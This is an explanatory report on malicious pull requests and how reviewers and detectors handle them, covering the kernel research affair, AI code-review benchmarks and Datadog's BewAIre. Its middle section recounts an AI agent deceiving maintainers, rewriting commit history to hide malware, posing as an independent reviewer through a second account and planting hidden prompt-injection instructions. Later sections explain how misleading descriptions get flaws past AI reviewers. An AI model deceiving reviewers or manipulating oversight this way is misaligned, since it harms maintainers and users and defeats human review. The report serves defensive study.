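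People confused accidental and planted flaws during the affair itself. A notice accompanying the removals described commits from the university's addresses as bad-faith submissions, although many were valid fixes. Kees Cook, a kernel developer who had helped with the audit, agreed in an exchange with Machek (2021) on the kernel mailing list that the wording should have separated malicious changes from valid fixes more clearly.

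The kernel community largely won the argument over consent. The researchers had not asked the maintainers to take part, and the university's ethics board had decided the project wasn't research on human subjects. Kernel developers, who had spent their time reviewing the patches, strongly disagreed. On 23 April 2021 the Linux Foundation asked for a full list of the flawed patches and the withdrawal of the paper. The researchers apologised the next day and withdrew the paper soon after.

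The board published its findings on 5 May. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* lists the board's recommendations, which include an internal review process for patches and a guide to good practice that the board would write with researchers. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering* (2021), the university called the project "inappropriately designed" and confirmed the findings, except that they had missed one email address, which belonged to a visiting student. Cook (2021) thanked the researchers for the apology and for helping to sort the matter out. The affair led to the kernel community's rules for researchers.

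### An AI agent that argued with its reviewers

Five years later, maintainers again received malicious code under false names, but this time no person had planned it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes the case in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had set agents the task of breaking into a simulated company network, given them internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. One agent, running Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos 5, looked online for another way in.

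The agent found an open-source network scanner and wrongly concluded that a machine in the exercise would install it. It then opened a pull request that combined a working bug fix with hidden code for downloading malware. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the hidden code would have skipped its malicious step during automated tests. Those tests never ran, because GitHub holds them for first-time contributors until a maintainer approves them.

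The first person to object publicly was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was not involved in the project. He found the pull request while looking for projects to contribute to, and warned on its page that it contained malware. The agent denied this and rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence. Over about 34 hours, it used three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after someone exposed it.

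The agent also used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report. The agent planned to post this comment a few minutes after replying from its first account "so it reads as independent feedback". The first account then thanked the second for the independent check.

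In a Reuters interview carried in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer then closed the pull request for security reasons.

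Accounts differ on the order of events. SC Media reports that Demir investigated the pull request first and then found a second trap, a bug report with hidden instructions for AI coding tools. The Hacker News reports that he tested the script from the bug report first and warned the maintainer afterwards. His test was risky because it briefly gave the agent control inside his isolated environment. The instructions were invisible on the normal web page, but software that read the report through GitHub's API would have received them.

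The case shows that an AI agent can carry on a deceptive argument with reviewers without anyone telling it to, and that the argument can make a correct reviewer doubt himself. It also suggests that maintainers shouldn't count a comment from an unknown account as a second review, however detailed it is, because the author of the change may control that account too. If a clean version of the code appears after a warning, they shouldn't take it as reassurance, but should go back to the version that prompted the warning and ask why the author changed it.

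One rejected pull request isn't enough to estimate how often maintainers would catch such an attack, and no one can know what this maintainer would have done without Demir's warning. AISI credits human review but adds that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Its own staff learned of the attack separately, from an alert about data leaving through the anonymity network Tor.

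Most reports of foiled attacks make reviewers look better than they are, because the attacks that reviewers miss usually stay hidden. This incident avoids that problem because AISI searched the transcripts of all 122 runs afterwards and would probably have found a malicious pull request that someone had merged. But the transcripts contain too few attempts on human reviewers to estimate a detection rate.

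Later work has measured how readily models begin such attacks. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic then replayed the episode from a point in the transcript where the original agent was already close to attacking. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, against 0–13% for three other models. Because of that starting point, these percentages overstate how often a model would attack from the start of a task. A maintainer's chance of catching such an attack has not been measured.

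## What AI reviewers catch in pull requests

In recent tests, the best AI reviewers caught about three in four known security flaws, but an author could sometimes change the reviewers' decision by rewriting only the pull request's description. Three studies from 2026 measured this effect and appear to disagree about its size. All three tested ordinary security flaws, not deliberately malicious code. Datadog and others have built separate detectors for malicious pull requests.

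### What the reviewer receives and does

An AI reviewer is a language model with instructions for reviewing code and, usually, tools for exploring the repository. A company can set up a general coding agent to run automatically whenever someone opens a pull request, or install a vendor's specialised review app. The reviewer posts comments and often recommends accepting or rejecting the change. By late 2025, about one in seven pull requests involved an AI review, according to figures from the company PullFlow cited in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026).

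AI reviewers receive text written by the change's author along with the code. According to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), the review tool PR-Agent puts the title, branch name and description into its prompt beside the diff, and CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, includes titles, descriptions and commit messages. This text can explain what the change is for, which the diff alone may not show, but a dishonest author can use it to give the reviewer a false reason to accept the change.

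Melo and colleagues gave the AI reviewers in SEVRA-Bench ten tools. The reviewers could fetch the pull request's description, list its changed files and commits, read earlier reviews, open any file in the repository and search the code. They could also comment on the change or approve it, which merged it. Melo and colleagues prompted them to read every changed file, optionally explore further, and then approve or decline the change with a reason. Each reviewer called a tool, read the result and chose its next step, repeating this until it submitted a decision.

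None of the ten tools ran the code, so a reviewer could read the tests but couldn't check a description's claim that they passed. Reviewers were also free to choose how much to explore, and some explored little. The one built on GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model, typically made the fewest tool calls of the eight.

### The same code with fifteen descriptions

SEVRA-Bench, published in June 2026, contains 2,250 pull requests, made by pairing each of 150 reversed security fixes with 15 descriptions. The reintroduced flaws cover ten of the most dangerous classes of software weakness, as ranked by the non-profit MITRE. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the descriptions.

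Some pull request descriptions contain claims that a reviewer can check against the diff, such as that the change only tidies the code. Others contain claims that must be checked against the rest of the repository, such as that a deleted safety check was redundant. A third group cites things outside the repository, such as an earlier approval or the needs of another program. The rest use pressure, jargon or padding to discourage careful reading.

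Melo and colleagues report two scores. The refusal rate is the share of these pull requests that the reviewer rejects. The security-reason rate counts only the rejections in which the reviewer identifies the underlying security problem. Another model judges whether it did, with some manual checks.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 had the highest refusal rates for every class of flaw, and their rates stayed above roughly 70% under every description. The refusal rates of the other five reviewers, built on DeepSeek V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, Grok Code Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, averaged about 20 percentage points lower and fell below 40% under the most effective descriptions.

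Security-reason rates also varied by type of flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored above 80% for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, and for code injection. They scored only 30% and 20%, respectively, for use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released. The scoring partly explains these low rates. Reviewers often described the memory error correctly but got no credit because they didn't explain how an attacker could exploit it, though a maintainer could still tell from the comment what to fix.

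Reviewers did best against claims they could check. When a description listed about ten harmless edits and the diff contained only deleted security code, GPT-5.4-nano often noticed the mismatch. It did much worse when the description cited an approval it couldn't look up. GLM-5 also did worst with claims of earlier approval. Of the code changes it accepted on that basis, it rejected more than 80% when they came with other descriptions. Melo and colleagues ran each review only once, so random variation may explain some of these reversals, but probably not most.

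The strong reviewers resisted the attacks in different ways. GPT-5.5 investigated more and rejected many changes that didn't match their descriptions, but it called out malicious intent in fewer than 1% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 called out malicious intent in about a quarter of its transcripts. Such an accusation could help the booking company by prompting someone to look at the author's other contributions.

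One of the 15 descriptions presents the change as maintenance of the build, the automated workflows or the test data, on the theory that reviewers read such changes less carefully. Melo and colleagues don't discuss its results separately. They group it with the claims that a reviewer can largely check, which reviewers tended to catch more often. The three strongest reviewers refused about 70% or more of the changes under every description, including this one. But because the actual change was still the same reversed security fix, the result is some evidence of how reviewers handle misleading labels and very little evidence of whether they would catch an altered build file.

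### How the selection of hard cases affects the scores

Melo and colleagues tested all eight reviewers on 1,062 of the 2,250 pull requests. They first ran two inexpensive reviewers, built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, and kept only the pull requests that at least one of the two approved.

This makes every reviewer look worse than it would on the full set, and it exaggerates the gaps between them. If a reviewer refuses 70% of the retained pull requests and would also have refused all 1,188 discarded ones, its refusal rate on the full set would be (1,188 + 0.70 × 1,062) ÷ 2,250, or about 86%. On the same assumption, a reviewer that refuses 35% of the retained set would score about 69%, so the gap between the two would shrink from 35 points to about 17.

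The filter especially disadvantages the two models that did the filtering, which are also among the eight reviewers. It kept a pull request only if at least one of them approved it, so their refusal rates in the filtering run can't average more than 50%. Their low rankings partly result from how the researchers chose the cases.

The filtering also complicates the comparison between descriptions. Pull requests described as already approved often fooled the two small models, so many of them stayed in the set. Those described as only tidying the code seldom did, so the ones that remained probably contain flaws that are harder to see. The code is therefore no longer the same across descriptions, and the true differences between descriptions may be larger than the scores suggest.

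SEVRA-Bench contains no benign pull requests, so it can't measure how often a reviewer would wrongly block the booking company's ordinary work. The security-reason rate doesn't measure this either, although it counts only rejections that give the right explanation. All 15 descriptions are written to get the change accepted, so the benchmark has no neutral description to compare them with and can't measure the overall effect of persuasion.

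### Telling a model that the code is secure

In a controlled experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues gave models one file at a time and varied only what the prompt said about the file's safety. One version of the prompt was neutral. They tested 247 vulnerable files from real projects and 250 repaired ones. The flaws were database and web-page injection in PHP and JavaScript, and memory errors in C.

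Of the five versions of the prompt, one didn't mention safety, two suggested or asserted that the file had a vulnerability, and two that it had none. The first version of the study, from March 2026, tested four models that were already old: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. A later version added Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, and brought the total to 14,910 queries.

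The table compares the neutral prompt with the strongest assurance that the file was safe, counting every flagged repaired file as a false positive.

| Model | Detection rate, neutral → told it is safe | False positive rate, neutral → told it is safe | Balanced accuracy, neutral → told it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% | 50.2% → 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% | 50.0% → 51.7% |
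| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% | 50.8% → 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% | 51.4% → 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% | 50.9% → 60.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% | 53.9% → 58.8% |

GPT-4o-mini went from flagging almost every file to flagging almost none. Its balanced accuracy was close to 50%, the score for guessing, under both prompts, so the drop in detection did not reflect a lost ability to tell vulnerable files from repaired ones. The assurance mostly changed how readily the models flagged code. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Shahriar and colleagues found something similar when they tested eight models with author names, task descriptions and earlier scan results. These cues affected how readily the models flagged code more than how well they distinguished good code from bad.

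The actual false positive rates are somewhat lower than those in the table because some repaired files contained other bugs. The researchers examined 240 alerts on repaired files and judged 181 to be false, while the rest pointed to real defects unrelated to the original flaw. They also checked the explanations for correct alerts and found that, with a neutral prompt, 46% to 71% were wrong, depending on the model. A high detection rate therefore often included alerts about something other than the vulnerability.

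The experiment put the assurance in the model's instructions, where a pull request's author normally can't write. The paper's tests of deployed reviewers were closer to a real attack. In those tests, fixed persuasive phrases had almost no effect, but an author who could keep revising the description after each rejection eventually got nearly all the flaws accepted.

### False comments in the code

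Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, studied comments, the notes programmers write inside code. He wrote 100 short samples in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and prepared up to eight versions of each that differed only in their comments. One version had no comments, some had accurate or neutral ones, and the others had false claims, such as that a security team had already approved the code.

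In code without comments, the five commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek Chat and Perplexity Sonar Pro) found 89–96% of the vulnerabilities. Of the three models that Thornton ran on his own machines, Llama 3.3 found 72%, Qwen 2.5 found 70% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found 53%.

Comments designed to hide the flaw had no statistically significant effect on any of the eight. Miss rates changed by amounts ranging from a fall of 5 points to a rise of about 4. Thornton also tried more elaborate deceptions on 30 of the samples, and they did no better than the simple ones.

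Llama 3.3's total number of misses barely changed with the false comments, but it missed 12 vulnerabilities that it had found without them and found 11 that it had missed. Thornton ran each combination only once, so the data can't show whether the comments or chance caused these changes. A real effect on the model's overall miss rate also remains possible, since the usual approximation for paired results gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 10. The evidence that the comments had little effect is much stronger for Claude Opus 4.6, where they changed the outcome for only one sample in 100.

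Thornton also tested ways to improve the reviewers. The best was to put a static-analysis tool's findings in the prompt as leads for the model to check. Such a tool searches code for known bad patterns without running it. Detection rose to 96.9%, from 92–94% for the four models tested without this help, and the models found 47% of the vulnerabilities they had previously missed.

Real projects will probably gain less from static-analysis leads. Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static-analysis tools could detect every vulnerability in the set, so the leads pointed to the right answer each time. The scoring may also have inflated the gain, because it counted any response containing a suitable keyword as a detection, and a lead that names the flaw supplies that keyword. The study didn't measure false positives, but real scanners raise many, and a reviewer that accepted them all would be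 tiring to work with.

The study was also the work of one person, who chose the flaws, wrote the code and comments, and set the scoring rules. Most samples were 15 to 60 lines in a single file, but a pull request to the booking service may depend on code in ten other files, and the reviewer has to decide which to open.

### Do the studies conflict?

Thornton's title suggests that AI reviewers are hard to fool, while the other two papers suggest the opposite. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers tested different things.

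Thornton's reviewers could usually see everything they needed. If a comment says a database query is safe and the unsafe query is on the next line, the model can compare the two. But many of Melo and colleagues' descriptions concern things the diff doesn't show, such as a check elsewhere in the repository or a decision in an old discussion. Within SEVRA-Bench, too, the claims reviewers could easily check were the least successful.

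The tasks differed as well. Thornton asked the models to find vulnerabilities, while Melo and colleagues asked for a general review and a decision to approve or reject. A reviewer can notice that a change removes a safety check and still approve it because the author has offered a plausible reason. Several of the SEVRA-Bench reviewers did this, repeating the author's explanation in their approvals. Thornton's scoring would have counted the first step as a success and had no second step to measure. (People are also far more likely to find a flaw when someone asks them to think about security.)

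Unlike in the other studies, the false assurance in the controlled experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues came from whoever was giving the instructions. Models learn to give instructions more weight than text they find in a file, so the large effect there doesn't contradict a small effect from comments. In both this experiment and Thornton's study, fixed, unsophisticated claims had little effect on security-minded reviewers. Alexopoulos and colleagues found the greatest danger when attackers could revise their text in response to a rejection, which attackers could not do in Thornton's study or in the one by Melo and colleagues.

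*Trusting the Tool* describes ALIBI, a study in which code comments containing invented safety claims, including fake tool reports, helped vulnerable code get past AI detectors. Thornton's similar experiment, on short programs, found no effect. The two studies used different comments, models and code, and no one has yet varied these one at a time on a shared set of samples. A company would be unwise to assume that comments are harmless based on Thornton's result alone.

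### Results on newer models

The three studies tested models released before June 2026. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested several newer models in October on the SecPRBench benchmark. Its 265 test cases come from nine large projects, including the browser Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly all are real code changes that first introduced a vulnerability by accident, so the reviewer sees the whole change, including unrelated edits and the developer's commit message.

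A reviewer got credit only if it correctly explained the cause of the flaw. Flagging the right line with the wrong explanation counted as a miss. The last column gives the share of cases in which the reviewer listed the right problem first. Its values are ranges because the judge, another AI model, didn't always record which item earned the credit.

| Model | Flaws found, of 265 | Detection rate | First item correct |
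|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 46–56% |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 45–57% |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 50–58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 47–55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 41–48% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 44–46% |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 43–46% |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 20–27% |

The differences among the top four are too small to be statistically significant. Models can improve quickly between versions. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. All eight models together found 242 of the flaws but still missed 23, far more than they would have missed if their mistakes were independent. The booking company would gain something from a second AI reviewer, but much less from a fifth.

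In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a different problem in a file that contained the vulnerability. A developer who fixes only the reported problem may then merge the vulnerability. Reviewers detected about 70% of vulnerabilities when the cause was in one file, but under 40% when it was spread over five or more.

In this benchmark, reviewers detected on average about half of the logic errors and nearly three-quarters of the memory errors. In SEVRA-Bench, however, security-reason rates for memory errors were low. Part of the difference is probably that SEVRA-Bench required reviewers to explain the security consequence, while Yang and colleagues accepted a sound account of what goes wrong in the code.

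Software designed for security review didn't always help. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's detection rate by 8.3 points compared with the same model in OpenAI's general coding tool, mostly because the plugin more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code software raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points on the cases it completed. But it cost about ten times the typical amount and reported more problems for someone to read.

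Yang and colleagues also gave the reviewers a repaired version of each change, and the judge never concluded that a report had correctly found the original flaw in it. This is weak evidence about false alarms, because the reviewers could still report other problems, and nobody checked whether those reports were right. SecPRBench leaves out changes to dependencies and build settings, and its commit messages aren't written to deceive. It shows that newer models are better at finding flaws, but it doesn't test whether a false description would mislead them less.

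### Checking the author's claims

Melo and colleagues recommend that a reviewer list the author's claims, then test each one against evidence. The reviewer then uses the pull request description to decide what to check, but does not treat it as a reason to approve.

Suppose the booking company's agent proposes deleting a check on who may view an appointment. The pull request's description gives four reasons: another part of the service already performs the check, the tests pass, a colleague has approved the change, and a new version of a library requires it. The reviewer should find the other check and confirm that every request goes through it. It should also run the tests, including one in which a stranger asks for someone else's appointment, look up the approval in a system that the author can't edit, and read the library's release notes. If it can't confirm one of the reasons, it should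 pass the question to a person and name the missing evidence.

Reviewers need to take particular care with tests that the pull request's author wrote or changed. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* points out that these tests can contain the same false assumption as the code, and so pass without proving anything. The paper introduces PRGuard, a reviewer that treats everything in the pull request as untrusted, including comments, documentation and tests. PRGuard first states a specific possible vulnerability, then searches the repository for evidence that each condition the vulnerability depends on is met.

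On 31 malicious pull requests, PRGuard blocked about as many as CodeRabbit but identified 1.38 times as many of the vulnerabilities. Its advantage was largest when the flaw was an omission, such as a missing permission check. Each system blocked 9 of those 14 cases, but PRGuard correctly identified three times as many of the flaws. The samples are small, and the people who built PRGuard also built the benchmark. However, the benchmark includes 50 benign changes, so unlike SEVRA-Bench, it can be used to measure false rejections.

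A simpler defence is to remove the author's text before the model sees the change. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this on the 32 pull requests that had got past a deployed reviewer. Deleting the description led to 16 rejections, and also deleting commit messages and code comments raised this to 28. They count this as a complete recovery because the reviewers had accepted four of the changes even with a neutral description.

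Removing commit messages and comments seems to work better than asking the model to disregard them. In the first version of their study, Alexopoulos and colleagues told one reviewer to ignore the commit message, but some of its reviews mentioned it anyway. The ALIBI study likewise found that separating the code from unverifiable comments protected a detector better than telling it to distrust them. Instructions still help somewhat. When Thornton told his models to treat comments as untrusted, the number of vulnerabilities they missed only when false comments were present fell from 14 to 4.

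Deleting comments also removes honest explanations of the code. Thornton advises against it because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without comments, but his figures also show that the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 rose. The rates with and without comments aren't strictly comparable, because the tests of defences appear to have included extra versions of the easier samples.

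The booking company could review each change twice, first without the author's description and then with it, and have the second review check the description's claims. If the reviewer objects only when it can't see the description, a person should find out which claim led it to drop the objection. Thornton tried a version of this with comments, counting a flaw as found if either review found it. The models found 35% of the flaws they had missed earlier, at twice the cost. Accepting an objection from either review will also produce more false alarms, which he didn't measure.

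Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that projects could stop using AI security reviews on changes from untrusted contributors, because an approval may give false confidence. But projects would then also lose the reviewer's correct objections. The company could instead keep the reviewer but remove its power to approve, so that it can request changes or call in a person while every merge still requires human approval.

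## Detectors built to find malicious code

An AI reviewer that looks for mistakes may find none in malicious code that works as its author intended. If the date package's maintainer plants code that steals passwords, that code can be tidy, handle errors properly and pass every test.

Malicious-code detectors try to infer the purpose of code. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main difficulty as the gap between capability and intent. A program that starts a build and a program that gives an attacker control of the machine can call the same function, so the call shows only what the code can do. To judge intent, a detector needs more evidence, such as where the program sends its data or whether the behaviour makes sense in a package described as a date parser.

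A detector built to find theft isn't designed to flag a safety check that an honest programmer left out. The AI reviewers in SecPRBench and SEVRA-Bench were scored on mostly accidental flaws, so the booking company can't use one kind of score to predict the other.

### Rules, sandboxes and models

A rule-based scanner checks a package's files and metadata, such as the author and version, against a set of rules and lists those that match. Microsoft's OSSGadget matches text patterns, and often raises an alarm because a README file or comment mentions a common download command. GuardDog, an open-source scanner from the monitoring and security company Datadog, also traces data through the code to see whether information about the machine reaches a network connection. It takes about 2.6 seconds per package, and a person can see which rule matched and correct it. But it misses attacks that nobody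 has written a rule for. In tests by Guo, Liu and colleagues, it flagged over 94% of the packages that sent out stolen data, but only 7% of those that assembled and executed new code while running.

Two of GuardDog's 22 rules, one for install scripts and one for suspicious links, produced more than 90% of its detections. These rules worked well on a collection where 72% of the malicious packages abused install scripts. Now that npm doesn't run these scripts by default, GuardDog may do worse on future packages unless its rules change.

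A sandbox-based detector runs the package on an isolated machine and records the files it opens, the commands it starts and the connections it makes. Disguising the code's text is less useful against this method, but the record covers only one run. Code that waits for a certain date, or acts only on a particular company's machines, may do nothing during the test. The hidden code in the Mythos 5 pull request would likewise have skipped its malicious step.

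Running a package doesn't show for certain whether its author meant harm, either, because ordinary packages also open files and network connections. Packj, a scanner that can add a sandbox run to its other checks, flagged 95% of the malicious packages in the npm tests but also about 64% of the benign ones.

One of the two kinds of model-based detector is a trained classifier. It turns a package into numbers, such as how often the package calls certain functions, compares them with patterns from labelled examples, and returns a score. The user chooses the score at which it raises an alarm. These classifiers can become outdated quickly. One decision tree, from a research detector called SAP, caught 87% of the malicious packages published in 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023, because the later packages were simpler and so looked more like ordinary ones.

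The other kind uses a language model, which reads the code and returns a verdict with a written reason. How well it detects malicious code depends heavily on what else it is given to read. Guo, Liu and colleagues ran two such detectors on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which they rebuilt from a published description, makes the model criticise its own first report, and it caught 44% of the malicious packages. IntelGuard caught 94% by giving the model similar known attacks, drawn from more than 8,000 threat reports, to compare with the code.

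The table covers some of the detectors in the study, which used 6,420 malicious and 7,288 popular benign npm packages. The false positive rates here are calculated from the study's precision figures.

| Detector | Method | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 91.6% | 79% |
| GuardDog | Rules that follow data | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Stricter rules that follow data | 46.1% | 0.1% |
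| Packj | Sandbox run plus other checks | 95.5% | 64% |
| SAP decision tree | Trained classifier | 65.6% | 0.07% |
| SocketAI, rebuilt | Language model alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with known attacks | 93.8% | 1.5% |

The scores of the two best all-round performers, IntelGuard and GuardDog, may be too high. IntelGuard shares several authors with the study, and its threat reports may describe some of the packages in the test. The researchers also used GuardDog and OSSGadget to find suspicious lines when they checked which packages were malicious, so an attack that neither tool pointed to was more likely to drop out of the test. SocketAI's score may be too low, because the study tested a rebuilt version that may work less well than the commercial service it is based on.

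Running several detectors together doesn't always help. If the booking company ran Packj without its sandbox alongside GuardDog and acted on an alarm from either, it would catch 665 more of the 6,420 malicious packages than with GuardDog alone, but it would also wrongly flag 6,015 more of the 7,288 benign ones.

### How BewAIre reads a change

Datadog's BewAIre uses a language model to label pull requests as malicious or benign. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version. The system extracts the diff, adds context such as the author and the type of repository, and asks the model about the intent behind the change. It sends malicious verdicts to the security team with an explanation.

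The model was less accurate on very large diffs, where a few malicious lines are also easier to hide. BewAIre therefore splits a large diff into chunks, preferably where a new file begins and otherwise at a line break. The model judges each chunk, and the whole change receives the most severe verdict, so one chunk judged malicious is enough to raise an alarm.

This rule also increases false alarms. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 7% (1 − 0.99⁷) of harmless seven-chunk changes. Splitting can also separate two pieces of code that look suspicious only when read together.

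Early prototypes flagged more than 10% of benign changes. Over six months, the team lowered this rate by adding labelled examples, describing common false alarms in the model's instructions, and excluding patterns it considered safe, such as demonstration environments. These exclusions could cause the system to miss attacks, although Datadog's attack testers tried to fool it.

According to the team's step-by-step description, the 2025 version began with pull requests already merged into the main branch. The same post also mentions scanning every pull request opened, so practice may have varied. An alert after the merge can still prevent a release, but it can't keep the code out of the repository.

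### What the 2025 figures imply

Lamb and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.03% and a balanced accuracy above 93.5%, both measured by the company on its own data. The post gives no overall detection rate, but a balanced accuracy of 93.5% would imply a detection rate of about 87% (2 × 0.935 − 1 + 0.0003).

This calculation assumes that both figures come from the same test, which is doubtful. The team describes its test set as "hundreds of PRs", and a single false alarm in a set that small would mean a rate above 0.1%. The 0.03% false positive rate probably comes from a larger number of changes seen in daily use. The estimate would change little, because even a false positive rate of 0.5% would raise the implied detection rate only to 87.5%.

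A bigger uncertainty is how many malicious changes the test contained. The team also reports an overall accuracy above 99.3%. If the three published figures are close to exact, about 5% of the test set was malicious, which would be 26 changes in a set of 500. If BewAIre caught 23 of those 26, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Separately, the team reports that BewAIre flagged every malicious commit linked to the known npm compromises in Datadog's collection.

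Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. If one in every 10,000 were malicious, the detector would raise about three false alarms a week (0.0003 × 9,999) and 0.87 correct ones on average. Its precision would be 0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 3), or about 22%, so nearly four in five alarms would be false even though the detector wrongly flags only three in 10,000 benign changes.

Three false alarms a week is a light load for a security team. The booking company, with 2,000 pull requests a year, would get fewer than one a year at the same rate. The missed attacks are more worrying, because a detection rate of 87% would let through about seven a year if there were one attack a week.

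### A cheap filter, then an investigation

By 2026 BewAIre had two stages, as Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe in *From single pull requests to full software packages*. An inexpensive model first reads every change and marks it as benign or suspicious. A stronger model then investigates only the suspicious changes, using tools to read other files, list earlier commits, look up dependencies and examine the author's history. For example, it can detect that someone added suspicious code in one commit and removed it in the next, even though the code doesn't appear in the final diff.

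In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with different prompts and settings. The models rarely missed a malicious package, but in 51% of the set-ups at least half of the alarms were false. The test used only 10 malicious and 93 benign files, so the exact figures mean little.

In a larger test on 370 malicious packages, Ryan and colleagues asked the models to identify the signs of malice. The models often recognised suspicious commands but missed 75% of the cases where a package's name imitated that of a popular package. The code alone doesn't show which packages are popular, so a model needs some way to look that up.

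BewAIre's filter had a similar weakness. It accepted web addresses that imitated Datadog's own. Because the filter has no tools, the team added an ordinary program that compares every address in the change with a list of likely imitations and passes the result to the model.

On 690 test changes, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false positives from 17 to 0. Those accuracies imply 18 errors before and one after, so each version missed one malicious change, and the second stage improved the results by dismissing false alarms. Doutre and colleagues don't give the number of malicious changes in the set, so these figures can't provide a detection rate. The second stage can't catch an attack that the filter has marked as benign, so the team made the filter more likely to flag changes.

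The test included at most 690 benign changes, so even with zero false positives, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.4% (3 ÷ 690, at 95% confidence). At that rate, 10,000 changes a week would produce about 43 false alarms, and if one change a week were malicious, only about one alarm in 45 would be correct. The true rate may be far lower, but this test is too small to show that.

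The 2025 and 2026 results aren't directly comparable. The 2026 result of 17 false alarms in 690 changes is a rate of at least 2.5%, about 80 times the rate reported in 2025. Probably the newer test set was much harder, or the filter flagged changes much more readily.

Datadog also extended the system to whole packages. These are often too large for the investigating model to read at once, so it receives a map listing each file's path, size and function locations, and selects which parts to open. The estimated cost is 2.5 cents for a package of median size, if 95% of packages stop at the filter.

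BewAIre detected 95.5% of the confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's collection. Datadog describes the false positive rate as low but gives no number. The collection may favour the detector, because packages that BewAIre flags and researchers confirm go into the training data, and the collection lacks attacks that everyone missed. In daily use, BewAIre checks for new versions of selected packages every 10 minutes. It flagged a malicious release of the npm package node-ipc within 5 minutes in May 2026, and Datadog told customers less than 50 minutes later.

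### The hackerbot-claw attempts

On 27 February 2026 hackerbot-claw, an account that claimed to be an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, opened a pull request in one of Datadog's public repositories. It had hidden a command in a file name, and a workflow that processed the names of changed files ran the command. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, gives the times of these events to the second.

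The pull request opened at 5:26:25 UTC, and the workflow ran the command 17 seconds later. BewAIre raised its alert at 5:26:58, 16 seconds after the command ran. The command failed, so the delay did no harm. Eighteen minutes later, the same account opened a second pull request. BewAIre flagged it too, but this time the code worked, and the attacker used it to add a harmless commit on a new branch.

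Other controls limited the damage. Datadog's rules prevented the workflow from changing the main branch or release tags, and from creating or approving pull requests. The workflow also had no critical secrets to steal. Engineers merged a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt.

Later that morning the account opened two issues in another Datadog repository, with instructions aimed at an AI workflow that sorts incoming reports. The Claude model in the workflow identified both as attempts to manipulate it and continued with its normal task, without any involvement from BewAIre. Hamsen and colleagues conclude that even a successful attack there couldn't have reached sensitive secrets or changed the code. They don't recommend relying on the model to refuse, and cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6.

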